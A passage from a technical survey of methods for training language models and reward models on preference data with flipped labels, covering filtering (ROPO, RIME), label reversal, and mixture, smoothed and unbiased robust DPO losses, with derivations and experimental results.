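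When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries, pairs with deliberately flipped labels made up 60% of the highest-loss fifth of the data under ROPO and about 34% under DPO. The other 40% under ROPO had labels that nobody had deliberately flipped, though some of those may have been wrong from the start.

### Recovering discarded prompts, and the results

Dropping a pair also drops its prompt. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to counter occupational discrimination, which could disappear from training because its label was wrong. To recover such prompts, ROPO samples three new responses from the model, pairs each with both original responses, and always treats the original as better. It then adds the pair with the lowest loss among these six to the data set. The procedure never uses the suspect label, but it assumes that the new response is worse than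 both originals. Picking the lowest loss also favours comparisons from which the model has little left to learn.

Win rates held up well with this combination of loss, filter and resampling:

| ROPO win rate (Liang and colleagues) | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added | DPO, 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 82.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 75.4% | 76.3% | 74.0% | 65.8% |
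| Mistral-7B, Reddit summaries | 79.0% | 77.8% | 75.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 68.9% | 69.4% | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 55.9% | 54.4% | 54.5% | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, Reddit summaries | 78.8% | 78.0% | 79.2% | 35.2% |

With 40% of labels flipped, ROPO lost at most 3.4 points, while DPO lost up to 22. With 20% flipped, the win rate on summaries for Llama trained with ROPO rose from 58.4% after the first pass through the data to 78.0% after the third, while it fell with DPO. In a 2025 version of the paper, Liang and colleagues add four kinds of noise meant to be more realistic, and ROPO again beat all the methods they compared it with.

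However, ROPO also beat DPO on summaries by 16 and 22 points when no label flips were added. Liang and colleagues attribute such gains to errors already in the data, but the resampled pairs might help even if every label were correct, since they add new comparisons against the model's own outputs.

In Liang and colleagues' tests of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the new loss, which keeps every pair, contributed about twice as much as the filter, although they call the filter the most effective component. DPO scored 82.7%, the new loss without any filtering 86.3%, the loss with the filter 88.1%, and the full method with resampling 87.7%. For Mistral, ROPO's lead over DPO was smallest on this data set, so the relative contributions could differ on summaries.

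The developer must also choose in advance what share of the labels to discard. Liang and colleagues tried 10%, 20% and 30%, found the two larger values better, and recommend 20%. If 40 of 100 labels are flipped, even a perfect filter that drops 20 pairs leaves 20 flipped labels among the remaining 80. If only 5 are flipped, the same filter must drop at least 15 correct labels.

### RIME's two thresholds

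RIME, designed for simulated robots, discards a variable number of labels and reverses the most suspect ones. It builds on PEBBLE, an algorithm that lets a robot explore before anyone compares clips, and adds a warm start for the reward model. When a label names a winner, RIME compares the ordinary loss, $-\ln p$, with its thresholds, where $p$ is the probability the reward model gives to that winner.

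The lower threshold rests on a short argument. Suppose that the loss on every correct label is at most $L$. The reward model then gives each correct label a probability of at least $e^{-L}$, so a flip gets at most $1-e^{-L}$, and its loss is at least

$$-\ln\!\big(1-e^{-L}\big)\approx-\ln L+\frac L2.$$

If $L=0.3$, the model gives correct labels a probability of $p\ge0.74$ and flipped labels $p\le0.26$, so the loss on a flipped label is at least 1.35. The two ranges overlap once $L$ exceeds $\ln2\approx0.69$, because the model may then give a correct label a probability below 50%. RIME's filter, like ROPO's, can separate the labels perfectly only if the model already predicts every correct label.

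Cheng and colleagues set $L$ to the largest loss among the labels used in the previous update, and make the threshold more lenient:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}}=-\ln L+\frac L2+u_t\,s.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses, and $u_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. The extra term is needed because a learning robot keeps producing unfamiliar clips, on which even correct labels can have a high loss. RIME trains on labels whose loss is below $\tau_{\text{lower}}$. It flips a label only when the loss exceeds $3\ln10\approx6.9$, which means the reward model gives that label a probability below 0.001. It leaves labels between the thresholds out of the current update but may use them later.

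Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six tasks, using a script that flipped up to 30% of the labels. RIME's average results over five flip rates beat PEBBLE's on five tasks and roughly tied on the sixth. They also compared RIME with other ways of handling noisy labels at a flip rate of 30%. The first two columns of results give the total reward, and the last two give the success rate.

| Method (Cheng and colleagues) | Walker | Quadruped | Pressing a button | Hammering |
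|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| PEBBLE, dropping the highest losses | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| PEBBLE, keeping every pair with the loss $1-p$ | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

The method in the third row uses the same term that ROPO adds to DPO. It discards nothing, and it nearly matched selection on the button task but fell well short on the hammering task. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 points for RIME on hammering. On the button task, removing the upper threshold lowered success from 80% to 51%, and removing the lower one lowered it to 35%.

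RIME failed at a flip rate of 45% on the walking task and 40% on a running task, even with ten times as many comparisons. But it succeeded with human labels that had about as high an error rate. Five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips, and almost 40% of their choices contradicted a reward formula written by experts. With 100 comparisons per student, RIME learned consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. The students' errors were probably less damaging than random flips, perhaps because many were on close comparisons. Other errors that depend on the clips are harder to filter, and Li and colleagues found that methods without a filter often outperformed RIME on them.

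### Reversing labels in language-model data

Flipping a label keeps the comparison in use but risks corrupting a correct label. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, reduce this risk with outside information, about 50 pairs whose labels are known to be correct. They identify suspect labels using perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns a text high probability. An output's log-perplexity is the average of $-\log\pi(\text{token})$ over its tokens. They subtract the log-perplexity of the recorded loser from that of the recorded winner, and a high difference marks a suspect label.

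With an unaligned model, this signal can't separate correct labels from flipped ones, because the differences for both form a single bell curve around zero. Kong and colleagues therefore train a helper model with DPO on the clean pairs, after which the differences form two overlapping curves. They fit two bell curves of equal width, centred at equal distances on either side of zero, and estimate the flip rate from the curves' relative sizes. They then retrain the helper in rounds on the clean pairs plus the noisy pairs with the lowest and highest differences, keeping the labels of the lowest and reversing those of the highest. Each round adds more pairs and moves the curves further apart. Finally, they take the round in which the curves overlap least and reverse every label whose difference is above the point where the curves cross.

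On Golden HH, a variant of HH-RLHF, a Llama-2-7B model trained on the corrected labels ranked outputs more accurately than plain DPO and two versions with corrected losses when 10% to 40% of labels were flipped at random. Random flips suit the method's assumption of two mirrored curves. A bias shared by the 50 clean labels could also lead the method to reverse thousands of others.

Wang and colleagues worked with the errors already present in HH-RLHF. They sorted the training pairs by the average score gap from their ten reward models, split them into tenths, and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on validation pairs, but reversing the labels in those tenths made them useful training data. Models trained on the next two tenths scored about 50%. The replies in these pairs can be very similar. In one pair, both replies to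 a request for a running routine just ask what kind of routine the person wants.

The way these labels were selected could produce much of this effect, which Wang and colleagues take as confirmation that the labels were wrong. The lowest tenths contain the labels that most contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, so a model trained only on them will learn the opposite pattern and do worse than chance, whether the labels are mistakes or reflect different tastes.

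*RLTHF* (2025) applied a similar procedure to whole data sets, reversing the 25% of HH-RLHF labels and 20% of Reddit summary labels that contradicted a reward model trained on all of them. DPO improved more with the reversed labels than with the originals on both data sets, which suggests that reversal corrected more labels than it corrupted. But a rule that can only keep or reverse a label handles near ties poorly. *PLC-DPO* (2026) adds a third outcome, treating each pair as correct, flipped or tied according to DPO's calibrated score gap.

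### What selection discards

Some of the labels these methods remove are correct but hard to learn, such as a label that depends on noticing a subtle factual error in a response. *RLTHF* notes that wrong labels and hard-to-annotate pairs are mixed together when a reward model ranks the data.

A filter can also entrench the model's early mistakes. A dropped pair no longer influences the model, so its loss is likely to stay high and the filter is likely to drop it again. By the end of training, RIME's lower threshold admitted only labels with $p$ above about 0.38 on the walking task and 0.49 on the button task, where the reward model was learning almost entirely from labels that matched its own predictions. Cheng and colleagues also tried five fixed thresholds in place of the moving one. On the walking task, four of them did worse than PEBBLE without a filter, and the strictest scored 98 against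 PEBBLE's 431. On the button task, all five beat PEBBLE.

Removing or flipping labels that contradict the model erases minority preferences, even if the model has learned the majority's view perfectly. If 60 of 100 people prefer A, 40 prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake, dropping every label that contradicts the majority leaves 60 votes to none, and reversing those labels makes it 100 to none. If random errors flip 30% of the original labels, 46 labels favour B on average, and a filter that drops them all removes 28 real preferences and only 18 errors.

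*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) argues for dropping hard pairs, because some are too difficult for a given model and training on them does harm even when the labels are right. Its method, Selective DPO, measures a pair's difficulty by validation loss, the loss when that pair is held out of training so that the model can't memorise it. In experiments with four fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback, training on the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's scores, so careless human annotators can't explain the result, though GPT-4 also makes errors.

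If the argument is right, a developer doesn't need to know whether a high-loss pair is mislabelled or just hard, because dropping it helps either way. But difficulty depends on the model, and a pair too hard for a small model may teach a larger one something, so the developer would have to repeat the selection for each model. Also, if the dropped pairs held a minority's preferences, an average win rate would barely reflect the loss.

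## Correcting the loss for a known error rate

A developer who knows the flip rate $\varepsilon$ can keep every pair as recorded and change the training loss to allow for the expected share of errors. Unlike filtering, this loss correction doesn't require deciding whether each suspect label is wrong. The mixture likelihood, label smoothing and the unbiased loss of robust DPO all assume the uniform flip model and use the same $\varepsilon$, but they behave very differently when a label contradicts the trained model's prediction. All three work for reward models as well as for DPO, because the only model output they use is $p$, the probability assigned to the recorded label.

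### The mixture likelihood

The standard loss, $-\log p$, treats the chance that a person prefers A as if it were the chance that the label favours A. With flips, these differ. A label can favour A because the person preferred A and the label is correct, or because the person preferred B and the label is a flip. Adding the two chances gives the probability of the recorded label, and its negative logarithm is the mixture loss:

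$$\mathcal L_{\text{mix}}=-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)\big].$$

Christiano and colleagues used this loss for reward models in 2017, six years before DPO. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so a label has probability $0.9p+0.1\times\tfrac12$. This equals $0.95p+0.05(1-p)$, the mixture with a flip rate of 5%.

With enough labels, the mixture loss recovers the true preference. Suppose 90% of people prefer A but 20% of labels are flipped, so A receives 74% of the labels. A model trained with the standard loss learns a probability of 74%. The mixture loss is lowest when the predicted share of labels, $0.8m+0.2(1-m)$, equals 0.74, which gives $m=0.9$.

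Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, reached the same loss by another route. They worked out how flips distort the score gap $\Delta$ and substituted the distorted gap into the standard loss, which gives

$$-\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1},\qquad a=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Since $p=e^\Delta/(e^\Delta+1)$, the fraction equals $p+a(1-p)$, which is the mixture probability divided by $1-\varepsilon$. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant, so they train a model identically. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that their loss beat earlier noise-tolerant methods across several data sets and model families.

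The gradient weight of the mixture loss is

$$w_{\text{mix}}=(1-p)\,\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon}.$$

The weight equals the probability that the label is correct, given what the model has learned, minus $p$. For example, suppose the flip rate is 20% and a label favours A, but the model gives A only a 10% chance ($p=0.10$). The probability of a correct label for A is $0.8\times0.1=0.08$ and that of a flipped label for A is $0.2\times0.9=0.18$, so the label is correct with probability $0.08/(0.08+0.18)\approx0.31$. The weight is $0.31-0.10=0.21$, compared with 0.90 in DPO.

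### Label smoothing, conservative DPO and IPO

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed a simpler correction in a 2023 note and named it conservative DPO. It averages the losses for the two possible labels:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{smooth}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log p-\varepsilon\log(1-p).$$

The formula is the same as label smoothing, an older classification technique that replaces the target "100% A" with, for example, "80% A and 20% B". Chowdhury and colleagues derive it from the mixture loss. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so the smoothed loss is never below the mixture loss. The two are equal at $p=0.5$ and differ widely when $p$ is near 0 or 1. At $p=0.99$ and a flip rate of 20%, the mixture loss is 0.23 and the smoothed loss is 0.93.

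For a single label, the smoothed loss is lowest at $p=1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, training raises $p$ to 0.8, a score gap of 1.39, and lowers it if it goes higher. Smoothing therefore limits how far a model can memorise one wrong label, while DPO has no such limit.

Smoothing doesn't recover the true preference. When a share $\tilde q$ of many labels favours A, the average smoothed loss is lowest when the model predicts a preference for A of $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\tilde q$, which applies the uniform flip formula a second time. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a true preference of 90% becomes 74% in the labels and 64% in the model. The model still scores the better output higher, but the score gap is 0.59 instead of the true 2.20. The standard loss gives a gap of 1.05.

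IPO, or identity preference optimization, also stops at a finite gap. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, designed it to prevent overfitting to small samples, not to correct flips. If 80% of people prefer A but the only three people asked all chose A, the ideal DPO solution gives B a probability of zero, however strong the penalty for leaving the reference model. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

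$$\mathcal L_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Here $\tau$ plays the role of DPO's $\beta$, and $h$ is the DPO score gap before multiplication by $\beta$. Suppose the reference model gives two outputs equal probability and everyone prefers the first. The ideal DPO model always produces the first output, while IPO produces it 62% of the time at $\tau=1$ and 99% of the time at $\tau=0.1$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained both methods on three outputs, with one comparison for each pair and a clear overall winner. DPO put all the probability on the winner at every value of $\tau$, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when $\tau$ was large.

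In DPO's units, with $\tau=\beta$, IPO's target is always a gap of 0.5, or $p\approx0.62$. Conservative DPO's target is $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which equals 0.5 when the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is about 38%. IPO therefore resembles label smoothing with a large, fixed $\varepsilon$. *C-3DPO* (2025) shows that DPO and IPO are the same kind of classifier with different target labels and losses.

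In IPO, if a share $\tilde q$ of the labels favours A, the ideal value of $h$ is $(2\tilde q-1)/(2\tau)$. Uniform flips multiply $2\tilde q-1$ by $1-2\varepsilon$ on every pair, which has the same effect as dividing $\tau$ by $1-2\varepsilon$. With plentiful data, a developer could undo the flips just by lowering $\tau$.

### The unbiased loss of robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for a loss that equals the clean DPO loss on average, even though training uses the flipped labels. Let $\ell_A$ be the standard loss for a label that favours A and $\ell_B$ the standard loss for one that favours B. The corrected losses $\hat\ell_A$ and $\hat\ell_B$ must average out to the clean loss whichever label is the true one:

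$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell_A+\varepsilon\,\hat\ell_B=\ell_A,\qquad (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell_B+\varepsilon\,\hat\ell_A=\ell_B.$$

These two equations have one solution:

$$\hat\ell_A=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_A-\varepsilon\,\ell_B}{1-2\varepsilon},\qquad \hat\ell_B=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_B-\varepsilon\,\ell_A}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

To check it, suppose the true label favours A. Averaging over the possible flip gives

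$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2\ell_A-\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\ell_B+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\ell_B-\varepsilon^2\ell_A}{1-2\varepsilon}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell_A=\ell_A,$$

because the $\ell_B$ terms cancel and $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2=1-2\varepsilon$.

If the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and 20% of labels are flips, the clean loss is 0.105. The corrected loss is $-0.63$ for a label that favours A and $3.03$ for one that favours B. Weighted at 80% and 20%, these average to 0.105. Each corrected loss is far from the clean value, so the correction is right only on average.

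The correction comes from general classification. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, presented it in 2013 with a separate flip rate for each class. In preference data, two rates could describe annotators who favour whichever reply appears first. Natarajan and colleagues also proved that the corrected logistic loss stays convex in the score, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. On an artificial task, their methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

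Smoothing and the unbiased loss look alike, but they change DPO in opposite directions. The losses for the two labels of a pair always differ by the score gap, so for a recorded label with gap $\Delta$,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{smooth}}=-\log p+\varepsilon\,\Delta,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{unbiased}}=-\log p-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\Delta.$$

Smoothing penalizes large gaps, while the unbiased loss rewards them. Papers sometimes confuse the two. For example, *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) labels the smoothing formula as robust DPO.

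Chowdhury and colleagues also considered the mixture loss but rejected it as biased, because its average over the flips differs from the clean loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues call the same loss unbiased, because its minimum is at the true preference. Both descriptions are correct, but for a developer who wants the right preferences, where the minimum is matters more than the value of the loss. On a single pair with plentiful labels, the mixture loss and the unbiased loss have their minimum in the same place.

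### How each loss treats a contradicted label

The extra terms change the gradient weight by a constant. Smoothing subtracts $\varepsilon$ from DPO's weight of $1-p$, and the unbiased loss adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The mixture loss multiplies DPO's weight by a factor that shrinks as the model and the label disagree more. At a flip rate of 20%, the weights are:

| Probability $p$ of the recorded label | DPO | Smoothing | Unbiased | Mixture |
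|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 0.03 |

At the start of DPO training, when $p$ is 0.5 for every pair, each method gives all labels the same weight. At this stage the methods differ only in step size, which the developer can adjust separately. They start to differ in how they treat suspect labels only once the model has learned enough for $p$ to vary between pairs.

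Under smoothing, a label that strongly contradicts the model's prediction still pushes the model strongly towards the recorded winner. Smoothing protects against errors by giving a negative weight to labels the model already predicts well, which lowers its confidence in them. If a label is flipped, this stops the model from memorising it completely, but the model can still move most of the way towards the wrong preference.

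The unbiased loss adds the same constant to the weight DPO gives each label. A contradicted label therefore gets more weight than in DPO, but less relative to labels the model agrees with. A label at $p=0.1$ has only 2.8 times the weight of one at $p=0.9$, compared with 9 times in DPO. Because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, the added weight favors the correct preference overall. If the flip rate is 40%, the constant is 2, every weight lies between 2 and 3, and training comes close to a simple majority vote.

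The mixture loss gives little weight to a label once the model strongly contradicts it. The weight peaks at $p=1/3$ when the flip rate is 20%, so uncertain pairs have the most influence. As with a filter, the disadvantage is that a model that has learned something false will barely respond to the correct labels that contradict it. At $p=0.01$, the weight of a correct label is 0.03 with the mixture loss and 1.32 with the unbiased loss. But the mixture loss never discards the pair, so the weight recovers if other data raise $p$.

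### A loss with no lower limit

The weight of the unbiased loss never reaches zero. At a flip rate of 20%, it stays above one third even when the model gives the recorded label a probability of 99.99%. The loss has no lower bound, because $-\log p$ approaches zero as the gap $\Delta$ grows, while $-\Delta/3$ keeps falling.

With many labels on the same pair, labels favouring the other response stop this growth. At a flip rate of 20%, if 74 of 100 labels favour A, the two sides balance when the model gives A a probability of 0.9. If 9 of 10 labels favour A, balance would require a probability of 1.17, which is impossible, so the gap grows without limit. When everyone truly prefers A, at least 9 of 10 labels will favour A in more than a third of cases.

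When each pair has only one label, only what the model has learned from similar pairs can limit the gap. Flipped labels also push the gap to grow without limit in the wrong direction. This problem is milder for DPO and the mixture loss, because their weights fade to zero as $p$ approaches 1. The mixture loss also has an upper limit, which is $-\log 0.2\approx1.61$ per label at a flip rate of 20%.

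The unbiased loss is also more variable than the clean one. The variance that flips add to a pair's loss is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,\Delta^2.$$

In the example above, where the clean loss is 0.105, the standard deviation is about 1.5. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that multiplying the loss by $1-2\varepsilon$ and limiting the network's outputs bounds the variance. But the multiplication also shrinks the signal, so it doesn't make the errors easier to average out.

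The runaway gap comes from combining the correction with the logistic loss. Chowdhury and colleagues note that their formula also works for IPO, where the corrected loss is a constant plus

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau(1-2\varepsilon)}\Big)^2.$$

This is ordinary IPO with a larger target. At a flip rate of 20%, the target grows by two thirds, but it remains finite for every pair.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

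Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on how much true reward a model trained with the unbiased loss gives up compared with the best possible model. If the data cover the relevant differences between outputs, the loss of reward is at most of the order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\beta(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of preference pairs and $d$ is the number of parameters. The number $\kappa$ is large if the fine-tuned model that generated the outputs rarely produced some kinds of output that matter, and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the gaps that the model can reach. With no flips, the formula becomes a bound for DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues describe this bound as the first for a practical method of this kind.

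The bound applies to log-linear models, in which the logarithm of an output's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a normalising term. A language model is roughly log-linear when only its last layer is trained. For a full neural network, the corresponding bound on the parameters includes a term that doesn't disappear however much data the developer collects.

The proof also assumes that the parameters are limited in size. This rules out the unlimited gaps that the loss would otherwise produce on finite data, so the guarantee doesn't show that an unrestricted network would avoid them. In practice, a developer has to impose the limit, most simply by stopping training early. Im and Li analyse training with a limited number of steps, but their theorem covers standard losses, not this correction.

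Finally, the developer must know the flip rate, and the flips must be random. If an attacker chooses the flips that do the most damage, correcting for an average rate doesn't undo that damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) handles a limited number of such flips by trimming, which leaves some pairs out of the objective. In experiments on three data sets, trimming worked well against attackers who flipped the most influential labels.

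### What keeping the errors costs in data

According to the bound, robust DPO needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels to reach the same performance. A perfect filter that removed exactly the flipped pairs would leave a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the data, so DPO would then need only $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ times as many.

| Flip rate | Loss correction | Perfect filter |
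|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times | 1.05 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 1.25 times |
| 30% | 6.25 times | 1.4 times |
| 40% | 25 times | 1.7 times |

If a task takes 10,000 clean pairs, a developer with 20% of labels flipped would need 27,800 pairs with loss correction, or 12,500 with a filter that removed every flipped label. Loss correction takes more pairs because the developer doesn't know which labels are wrong. A better loss can't close this gap, because on a near tie a label with a 20% chance of being flipped carries only 36% of the information in a clean one.

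No developer has a perfect filter, because recognising every flipped label would require already knowing the preferences that the model is supposed to learn. Even knowing them fully wouldn't be enough, because an honest minority choice looks the same as a flip.

An imperfect filter can still reduce the amount of data needed. If 20 of 100 pairs have flipped labels and the filter drops 12 of those along with 8 correct ones, the remaining 80 pairs have a flip rate of 10%. Correcting for the remaining flips would then require collecting about twice as many pairs as with clean labels, compared with 2.8 times as many without the filter. This calculation assumes that the filter drops correct labels at random. The dropped ones are likely to be hard or unpopular judgments, so the remaining data would misrepresent people's preferences, and collecting more of it wouldn't help.

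### Experiments with film reviews

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested the unbiased loss on completing film reviews in a positive tone, a task where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. GPT-2 Large, a small language model by current standards, received the first 20 tokens of a review and wrote four continuations. They kept only pairs of continuations whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, and trained on 10,000 pairs after randomly flipping 40% of the labels.

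The rewards after 1,000 training steps appear below, next to the score gap that would minimize each loss with unlimited labels, a 40% flip rate and a clear winner in every pair. The gaps are calculated from the loss formulas, with smoothing set to the true flip rate. SLiC's hinge-shaped loss is lowest at a gap of 1.

| Method (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Ideal score gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased loss | no limit | 0.99 |
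| SLiC | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Smoothing | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| DPO on clean labels | no limit | 0.99 |

The unbiased loss matched training on clean labels and reached 0.99 within 200 steps. DPO was less stable, falling from 0.93 at 200 steps to 0.72 at 400 before it recovered. Smoothing did worse than no correction.

The rewards follow the ideal gaps closely, so smoothing and IPO may have done badly because their losses keep the model near its starting point when 40% of the labels are flipped. The task suits large gaps, since a review can hardly be too positive for the classifier. The experiment shows that the unbiased loss can undo the compression caused by flips, but it shows little about the harm that runaway gaps might do on other tasks. Choosing $\beta$ separately for each method would make the comparison fairer, because a lower $\beta$ also lets the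 model move further.

The same team also applied the corrections to a reward model, then used it to train the language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The average reward was 0.78 without correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss, against 0.99 with clean labels. Smoothing helped here, although it compresses a reward model's scores in the same way. It may be more useful when the main problem is that the reward model overfits. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the second *Secrets of RLHF* paper, which studied reward models earlier, also found that the smoothed loss beat standard training on noisy preferences.

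### Experiments with dialogue

For dialogue, Chowdhury and colleagues used Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons without flipping any labels. They measured how much each method improved the win rate against the data set's preferred replies, relative to the fine-tuned starting model. Llama-2-13B judged the replies of GPT-2 Large, and GPT-4 judged those of Llama-2-7B.

| Improvement over the starting model (Chowdhury and colleagues) | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-7B |
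|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| Smoothing, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Unbiased loss, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The unbiased loss came first with both models, but by a much smaller margin than on the film reviews. These results are closer to ordinary use because the errors are the annotators' own. However, the researchers chose $\varepsilon=0.1$ because it worked best for the unbiased loss, then used the same value for smoothing, which might have done better with a different one. The result also doesn't prove that the unbiased loss corrected errors. At this setting, it also adds 0.125 to the weight of every label, which could help by moving the model further from its starting point even if no label were wrong.

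### Choosing the flip rate

Developers rarely know the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the dialogue data and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons. Natarajan and colleagues also chose their rates by validation.

The held-out labels contain flips too, but under the uniform flip model the most accurate candidate still has the highest expected accuracy on them. At a flip rate of 20%, true accuracies of 80% and 75% become measured accuracies of 68% and 65%, and the smaller difference takes more data to detect. Choosing by the standard loss on these labels would be a mistake, because that loss is lowest for a model that predicts the noisy labels rather than the true preferences.

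Published guides favour small values of $\varepsilon$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that 0.05 to 0.2 covers most real annotation noise. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training library, gives 0.1 as a typical value for robust DPO. These values are rightly lower than some error rates inferred from annotator disagreement, because much disagreement comes from near ties, which the Bradley-Terry model already covers, and $\varepsilon$ should cover only the remaining errors.

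Developers also need to check which correction their software applies. A 2024 version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* listed one setting, `label_smoothing`, for both conservative DPO and robust DPO. A value of 0.1 could therefore penalize large gaps or encourage them, depending on a second setting. The current documentation lists `label_smoothing` for robust DPO and another method, EXO, but no longer for conservative DPO.

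A wrong value has different effects on each loss. Suppose the true flip rate is 20%. With plentiful labels, the model would learn these probabilities for the better output:

| Assumed flip rate | Mixture or unbiased, true preference 90% | Mixture or unbiased, true preference 60% | Smoothing, true preference 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 56% | 74% |
| 10% | 80% | 57.5% | 69% |
| 20% | 90% | 60% | 64% |
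| 30% | 100% | 65% | 60% |
| 40% | 100% | 80% | 55% |

If the assumed rate is too low, the mixture and unbiased losses correct only part of the compression. If it is too high, they turn moderate preferences into strong ones. At the entries of 100%, the score gap grows without bound. The mixture loss widens it with steadily less weight, while the unbiased loss keeps widening it. With smoothing, a higher assumed rate only shrinks the gap, and the better output stays ahead at any rate below one half.

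Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate does not harm the mixture loss, and they recommend a value high enough to cover the possible noise. Their proof assumes that a correct label always favors the better output. The model should then give that output a 100% chance of winning, and it reaches the same solution even if the assumed flip rate is too high. But if 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, assuming a flip rate of 40% when the true rate is 20% triples A's lead in the model, from 20 percentage points (60–40) to 60 (80–20). The recommendation is therefore safest for questions with a clear right answer.

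Some methods estimate $\varepsilon$ during training, so the developer doesn't have to choose it. Even a well-chosen single value can't describe annotators who make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps the mixture loss but gives each pair its own flip rate. Corrections that use one rate for all pairs do less well in later tests where the noise depends on the content.

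## Estimating how far to trust each annotator and each label

If one annotator reverses 5% of labels and another reverses 35%, correcting both with a single flip rate of 20% discounts the first annotator's labels too much and the second's too little. A developer who knows which annotator gave each label can estimate an error rate for each person, even without knowing any of the correct labels.

### Grading annotators without an answer key

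Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on this problem in medicine, where patient records contain errors and the true response may not be available. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts with a guess at either the true responses or each observer's error rates. It then alternates between estimating the error rates by counting each observer's mistakes against the estimated responses, and using those rates to work out the most probable responses.

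Suppose three annotators compare A and B, and the current estimates of their reliability (the probability of giving the right answer) are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The first picks B and the other two pick A. If A is right, the chance of these three labels is $0.1\times0.6\times0.6=0.036$. If B is right, it is $0.9\times0.4\times0.4=0.144$. Assuming A and B were equally likely to be right beforehand, the expectation step gives B a probability of $0.144/0.180=0.8$ of being right, even though most annotators picked A.

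In the maximization step, each annotator's new reliability is the average probability that their labels are right. This pair contributes 0.8 to the first annotator's average and 0.2 to each of the others'. The procedure then uses the new reliabilities to recompute the probable answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. Each round leaves the recorded labels at least as probable under the model as before, and Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". However, it can converge on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

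### Crowd-BT: reliability for comparisons

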